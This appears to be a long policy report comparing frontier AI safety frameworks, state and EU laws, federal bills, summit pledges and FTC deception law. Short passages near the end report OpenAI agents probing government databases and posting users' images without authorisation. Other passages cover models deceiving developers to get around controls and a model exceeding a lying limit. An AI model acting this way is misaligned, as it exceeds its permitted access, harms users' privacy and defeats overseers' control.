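Pension funds and other diversified investors have a good financial reason to want stronger safeguards. A fund with $100 billion spread across the economy might have $2 billion of it in one AI developer. If weak safeguards made the developer 10% more valuable, the fund would gain $200 million. But if they also raised the probability of a disaster that would wipe out 40% of the fund's total value, an increase of half a percentage point would cost the fund $200 million on average, cancelling the gain. With any larger increase, the fund would be better off if the developer had stronger safeguards.

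An investor with all its money in that one developer would earn the 10% gain on everything it has, so it would come out ahead on average until the chance of total loss rose by about nine percentage points. Founders, early employees and specialist funds are closer to this position than pension funds are.

The diversified investor's case has two weaknesses. Nobody can measure the change in probability, so a fund manager has to weigh a visible profit against a guess. And slowing AI down might reduce the value of the whole portfolio, because AI companies accounted for almost three-quarters of the gains in the main US share index in 2026, according to The New Republic.

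Other critics think the funders of expensive training runs will never tolerate much delay. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power leave developers little choice but to maximise profit. In their view, even a company founded to promote safety must do this to stay at the frontier, and will discard its safety policy once the policy becomes inconvenient.

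Anthropic's spending commitments partly support this argument. They total $69.8 billion a year, or about $8 billion over six weeks, the minimum length of the training delay Anthropic announced on 30 November. The delay costs far less than $8 billion because the company can use much of the computing power this money buys to serve customers or study safety. But a delay of a year or more would be hard to finance unless revenue from existing models covered it.

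The announcement counts against the strongest version of the argument. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later, the company held back its new models. Investors had bought the shares knowing that the founders could do this, and they had no vote on it. The episode shows that a well-funded company can delay a release when its founders are in control, but it is weaker evidence about a developer that needs to raise money soon.

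Funds that own shares in many developers could avoid the usual objection that caution helps a rival. An index fund may already hold Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and Anthropic could soon join the Nasdaq-100. Such a fund loses little if one of these companies overtakes another, so it can ask all of them at once to meet the same minimum standard. It can't threaten to sell, because it has to hold whatever is in the index, and its votes can't defeat the founders at Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic. No founder has a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon, so a group of large funds could win a shareholder vote there.

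## Laws that require a published framework

The law binds even a company whose founder holds most of the votes and can ignore the other shareholders. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that make at least part of a frontier safety framework a legal duty. Such a law has to specify which developers it covers, what they must publish, whether they must follow what they publish, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are for a breach.

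### How California's law works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a rich company therefore counts as large.

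Outsiders can't easily tell which developers are above the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models above it in the research group Epoch AI's database in May 2026. It concluded that the law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they used, and Anthropic has published a document to comply with SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered.

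A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights. The main change from the voluntary system is the requirement to comply, which makes it illegal for a developer to break its own published rules. The developer can still rewrite those rules, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so a weaker rule can be in use for a month before the public hears of it. Anthropic's own policy requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

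By the time the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. No one routinely checks whether the developer complies, but the attorney general can sue over a breach, most likely after a complaint or a tip from an employee. The law protects such employees against retaliation.

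The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in less than half an hour, so the fine alone won't deter it. A court's finding that the developer had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more, because customers and investors would hear about the finding.

Even so, a large developer would now break Californian law if it released a new frontier model without publishing anything about its safety tests, as xAI did with Grok 4 before the law took effect.

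### How the other laws differ

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm.

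| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller ones the EU's AI Office selects | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | As in California | Developers of frontier models |
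| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary where needed | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes, if it signed the Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | As in California | Annual independent audit |
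| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in California |

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so the EU helped outside experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Companies that sign and follow the Code can easily show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it by other means.

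Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that requires a framework. Meta, which is still bound by the Act, refused to sign any of the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's penalty for a single violation.

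Lawmakers have disagreed most about outside assessment. CSIS reports that Californian legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, and only Illinois kept one in the law it passed. Signatories of the European Code can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work.

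### The thinnest framework California allows

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics. A developer that wants to promise as little as possible might be able to comply with one sentence on each.

| Topic in SB 53 | Minimal text |
|---|---|
| Use of standards and best practices | We read new standards every year and adopt those we find useful. |
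| Capability thresholds | A model is dangerous if the chief executive concludes that it would enable an untrained person to kill more than 50 people. |
| Safeguards | We apply the safeguards that the chief executive considers appropriate. |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | The chief executive reads a summary of the test results before deciding. |
| Outside assessors | We decide for each model whether to use any. |
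| Updates | We review this document every January. |
| Security of unreleased weights | We limit access to staff who need it. |
| Safety incidents | The security team investigates incidents and reports them as the law requires. |
| Internal governance | The chief executive is responsible for carrying out this framework. |
| Risks from internal use | The chief executive considers these risks before approving extensive internal use. |

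This framework fits on one page, but it would still bind the developer. The company would break the law if its chief executive released a model without reading the summary of the tests. It would also have to publish the main results for each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A journalist could then compare its tests with its competitors' tests.

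The attorney general could object to the document, but only on narrow grounds. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A court might decide that leaving every safeguard to the chief executive's judgement is not a protocol, and that the developer had therefore failed to write a framework. The law also requires the thresholds to address harms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a developer that tested only for disasters killing a million people would probably not comply.

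These arguments could force the developer to write more, but not to do much else. SB 53 does not limit how likely a catastrophe may be, set a minimum standard for safeguards, or require a dangerous model to stay off the market. The legislature wrote in the introductory findings that public safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings impose no duty. If the developer clearly described weak safeguards and then followed its description, no California regulator could object under this law that they were too weak.

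The law can even make a strict framework riskier for a company than one that promises little. Suppose a developer promises to give outside testers four weeks with every new model but once gives them only three. It has broken its framework and could face a penalty. A competitor whose one-page framework doesn't mention outside testing could give testers no time at all and still comply.

New York came closer to regulating the safeguards themselves. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban before she signed the act that December.

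The one-page framework would not be enough in Europe, where the AI Act requires a developer to reduce serious risks, whatever its own documents promise. The Code's safety chapter also requires signatories to define in advance what level of risk they would accept, justify that level, and hold back any model that exceeds it. The AI Office can reject a signatory's reasoning. How much this protects the public will depend on whether the office has enough experts to challenge a frontier developer on, for example, a new model's ability to design viruses.

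### Separate compliance documents

A law that makes a company follow its framework gives the company a reason to choose carefully which document counts as the framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. OpenAI also keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

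There is a good argument for keeping the legally required document separate from the voluntary policy. If every sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. Keeping the two separate lets a company announce a difficult goal, such as better defences against state-backed thieves, without risking a penalty if it falls short.

The disadvantage is that the strictest promises may lose their legal force. Anthropic's RSP requires full external review of certain Risk Reports. If the company skipped such a review and its compliance framework didn't require one, the attorney general could not penalise it for failing to follow that framework. The company might still be liable if it had misled the public, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. But the ban does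 not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that intended to hold the review and later changed its mind would have a defence.

A compliance document can still be stronger than the voluntary framework in some areas. OpenAI's compliance document, for example, covers much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does. But both companies' compliance documents look weaker on the internal use of models.

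The legally required document is clearly an improvement when a developer would otherwise publish little. But when a leading company publishes one, it gives competitors a lower standard to match. A competitor can copy Anthropic's compliance text and claim to match "Anthropic's framework".

Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring companies to follow everything they publish about catastrophic risk, but companies would probably respond by publishing less. A minimum standard for the legally required framework would avoid that problem.

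### The complaint about OpenAI

In the best-known alleged breach of SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI's defence was that the rule was ambiguous. Before SB 53, nobody outside the company had the authority to decide what the rule meant. Now a court could decide, if the attorney general sued. Good faith would not be a complete defence, because the good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to follow a framework. It could still reduce the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is.

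The complaint is about a release that had already happened, and a lawsuit could take years. SB 53 can therefore punish a developer for breaking a promise, but it is a poor way to stop a dangerous model in time.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules also have a large gap. A developer must report the theft of model weights, or the loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A bill now before Congress would remove the injury condition.

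### Federal bills and independent verification

Some members of Congress want the government to test models itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy in 2025, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the job to the National Security Agency. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check a new model for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which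 might happen if the agency were understaffed.

Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would build on the companies' own frameworks. It divides developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
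| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Follow and publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill's spending test would cover some well-funded laboratories that California's revenue test misses. A company that had earned $100 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would count as large under the bill but not under California's law. A company with no revenue would avoid the main duties under both.

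The compliance auditor would check only whether a company had followed its framework, so a developer could pass easily by following a one-page framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. A Commerce Department official would license verifiers after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

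The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on new findings. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million a day. For most other violations it could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million if the violation continued for a year.

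Developers would choose their own verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This rule should encourage verifiers to report faults. It is less useful against a very rare catastrophe, because a lenient verifier could do business for years before anything exposed its mistake.

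The standard may also be too loose. The bill treats protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its probability and size. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Few people would accept such odds from a nuclear plant, and the standard allows more risk as models become more profitable. The official could partly correct this when setting the minimum requirements for frameworks, which would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

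Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft that they released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would have required audits every six months. The July bill requires a compliance audit once a year. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

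The November elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The existing bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

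### Attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. AI companies have long wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws so that they have to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Depending on its details, a federal law could strengthen the state rules on frameworks or remove them.

Attempts to override state AI laws without replacing them with anything comparable have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.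 The department set up the task force in January 2026, but other parts of the order had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The group is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute. An agency can sometimes displace state law, but only with authority from Congress.

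Political pressure has worked better than legal argument at stopping these laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died there. Fiefia has since won a seat in that senate and plans to try again.

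The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan contained federal rules on frameworks and audits, but in exchange it would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the ban, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

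The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and could still protect minors.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses the effect of this clause. Under her version, the federal law would be a minimum, and any state law that protected the public better would survive. Broadband Breakfast noted ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. Its effect will depend largely on who decides which law is more protective. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but allow more time to report an incident, and a developer could argue that the state's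 law was weaker overall. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would avoid this problem.

As of early December 2026, Congress had neither passed a law on frontier frameworks nor overridden the state laws. The original clause would make federal law the maximum, so if that law defined an adequate framework weakly, no state could require more of a developer's competitors. Trahan's version would make federal law the minimum, so a single large state could still raise the standard for every developer that wanted to do business there.

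### Small companies and immature practice

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some may withdraw from states where they can't afford to comply. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

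This argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against laws on frontier frameworks. Schruers's examples included conflicting rules on checking users' ages, which can affect a small website. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors says in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only a "handful" of companies and leaves start-ups alone. Although thresholds don't address the separate charge that large companies shape rules to suit themselves, they keep the direct cost away from small ones.

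The worry that laws will lock in immature practices is more serious. Developers only began writing frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic has already abandoned its early lists of required tests and controls. If a statute had copied those lists, companies might still have to run tests that no longer revealed anything.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem. The act has verifiers judge whether each framework is adequate instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, so verifiers can change their methods as the science improves. King is convincing about rigidity, but verifiers would still lack a proven way to show that safeguards keep risk below a stated limit. They could at least reject a framework that left out basic governance.

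SB 53 prescribes almost nothing, which is a simpler way to avoid locking in current practice, but this flexibility also permits a one-page framework.

The computing thresholds are the part of these laws most likely to become outdated. As training methods improve, models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may become as dangerous as models above that threshold are today. The EU's AI Office can bring such a model under the strictest rules itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Regulators could therefore exempt more developers, but they would need a new law to cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

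## Pledges to governments, and developers who stay outside them

A government that has no law on frontier AI, or doesn't want one, can ask developers for a public promise instead. A pledge can set a deadline for a company to write its safety policy, which it could otherwise do whenever it likes or never. The signatories are also listed publicly, and critics can quote the pledge when a company falls short. Most pledges don't make anyone responsible for checking compliance, and a company that breaks one usually loses only some goodwill.

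Companies kept their early pledges unevenly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's testing institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared companies' public conduct with eight promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting model weights, which outsiders can't easily check.

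### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France held on 10 and 11 February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) was demanding for a voluntary document. A company had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and give examples. The thresholds had to be clear enough for someone to assess whether a model had breached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

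But the signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly. A company could therefore weaken its promise to halt and arguably still comply. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and published its reasons. The text has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later gave themselves one.

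The table shows how the first sixteen signatories did. It combines publication dates with an undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by the deadline and a fuller framework six months later | xAI |
| Published something related, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
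| Had published no framework when METR made its list | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Four more companies joined later. Nvidia and the start-up Magic published frameworks, but the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax did not, so in all, eight of the twenty signatories failed to keep their pledge.

The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline and found lower compliance, concluding that ten of the first sixteen companies had missed at least one part of the commitment. Meta was among the ten, even though it had published a framework on time. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found every company's thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

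More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, many in the days before the French summit. The deadline did more to get frameworks published than to improve their quality, since a company could meet it with a weak one.

The companies that failed faced no formal consequences, because the commitments contain no penalty and don't make anyone responsible for investigating a breach. Mistral, a French developer, is the clearest example. Axios reported in July 2026 that Mistral had received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. Four months later, President Emmanuel Macron of France included the company among the first signatories of another safety declaration.

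### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework on time, but critics accused it of breaking another part of the Seoul commitments. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a model card (also called a system card). Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on every major release that advanced the state of the art.

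Three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, which one AI governance expert called "meager". A longer report followed in late June. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that on 29 August, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused the company in a letter of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter, and its members asked their representatives to sign.

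The parliamentarians wanted Google to

- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it
- publish safety results on a fixed timetable
- name the government agencies and independent groups that tested each model, with the dates of their tests.

The request for a definition was sensible because Google had called the March release a "preview". The Seoul text commits its signatories to public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on each new model, so Google could claim to have kept its word while its critics claimed it had not.

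Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It also confirmed that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which the letter had accused it of refusing to confirm. This was a small but real concession, made five months after the release. The complaint left unresolved the question of when Google had to publish its tests, and the company faced a similar dispute over Deep Think in February 2026.

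The definition of a frontier model leaves another gap, because the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that its reasoning models were stronger and that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A developer with a stronger model can use this argument for every cheaper model it releases, even a dangerous one.

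### The US order on testing before release

In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The tests focus on cyberattacks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency runs them using classified benchmarks. UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause in the order that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

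The White House finalised the detailed framework by the start of August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nobody outside the process knew what standard a model had to meet. Neither the government nor the developers had to publish the results or disclose which companies had taken part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive".

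There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test and some questions might help attackers. But these reasons don't justify hiding which developers took part or whether a model failed. Without that information, the order lacks the main advantage of a public pledge, which is that journalists and customers can embarrass a company for staying out.

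Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. The White House has denied any such aim. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress in November, would nevertheless require a similar review.

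### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Under it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process.

AI Central, a blog that regards the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors, counted 308 words in the accord and found no deadlines, no named auditors and no penalties. It also noted that the text uses "should" throughout, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The later agreement to hire auditors by 31 December did add a deadline.

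AI Central argues that every signatory already had all four controls. That is roughly true of Anthropic but doubtful for weaker companies such as xAI, which has no known oversight body. The accord therefore requires the most change from developers with the weakest governance. It also includes Meta and xAI, neither of which helped found the industry's proposed standards body.

A weak pledge can also replace a stronger one, as when OpenAI tied its November evaluator programme to the accord rather than to the broader promise Altman had made in September.

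The accord may matter in the longer term mainly because it acknowledges that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress codified only those measures, the law would make auditors and board committees compulsory but would not require a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary had joined the discussion.

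The list of signatories was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. xAI is on neither list.

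By signing, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to have a way to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The mention of internal use is welcome because many rules on frontier AI apply only at release. But the text doesn't specify what finding would oblige a company to shut a model down.

The promise on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with their existing arrangements, so a company that allows very little outside testing could sign without changing anything. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this has little effect in a country without such standards.

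The most useful promise may be to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and store them in a shared public collection. Outsiders could then compare developers without first working out how each company described its tests. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked enforcement power, and the signatories did not agree on a common limit to risk.

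### How the pledges compare with leading frameworks

| Document | Thresholds | Halting | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company sets its own | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | The company explains what part outsiders play, if any |
| June 2026 order | Classified government benchmarks for cyberattack | No duty | Voluntary government testing before release |
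| White House accord | None among its four measures | None among its four measures | External auditor |
| Paris Call | A common framework, still to be written | A means of shutting models down, but no rule for when to use it | Independent evaluators where appropriate |
| Anthropic's framework | Written thresholds for four risks | Delay only in limited scenarios | Full external review of some Risk Reports |
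| OpenAI's framework | Two levels for each risk | Development halts at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards | Where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

The Seoul commitments are the oldest of the four but still the strongest on paper. The three agreements from 2026 contain no public threshold, so they add little to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks apart from the auditor and the promise about shutdown during internal use.

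Governments seem to have weakened their texts to get more signatures, which did not always work. A vague text can still be worth having if it brings in a company that would otherwise promise nothing, as the accord did with Meta and xAI. But Google did not sign the Paris Call, which required little of signatories, even though it had signed the much stricter Seoul text.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

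US consumer-protection law can make some broken promises illegal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

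The Federal Trade Commission has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of telling users they could keep information private and then making some of it public. Facebook accepted an order that forbade further deception, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so most of the financial threat comes from the penalties for violating the order that follows.

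A safety claim could lead to the same result. Suppose a developer states on its website that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without such a test. The statement is false, and a business customer might have relied on it. The case would be much harder if the developer had written only that it intended to arrange outside tests. A company may honestly change its plans, so the FTC would probably have to show that the developer never meant to arrange the tests or kept advertising the plan after dropping it.

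xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the company's own limit on lying, is one of the better candidates for a case. The rule contained a number, the breach followed within a week, and customers care whether a model lies to them. xAI could still argue that the rule didn't cover a programming model. There is no known FTC case over a frontier safety framework, so nobody can be sure how a court would treat that defence.

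Most framework promises would be harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found them so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Promises to governments raise a further problem because the law protects consumers. A promise in a summit declaration may not mislead any customer unless the company repeats it on its website or in its advertising. And customers may not care much about some of the most important promises, such as protecting model weights from foreign spies.

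The FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September 2026. According to AI Central, it covers how the companies contained their AI agents and what they disclosed about a series of incidents. OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, and had separately posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. Of these incidents, the posting of users' images is the closest to the FTC's usual privacy cases.

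According to the blog, the commission also plans to demand documents and testimony from both companies and from METR, which examined several of the incidents. Testimony from an outside evaluator could show whether a company's public account matched what its staff knew, but demanding it could also make developers more reluctant to give evaluators access. The inquiry is not known to concern promises in safety frameworks, but it could show how far the commission will go in treating a misleading account of AI safety as deception.

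### Chinese developers

Western pledges have had little visible effect on Chinese developers. None of the three that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in mid-2026.

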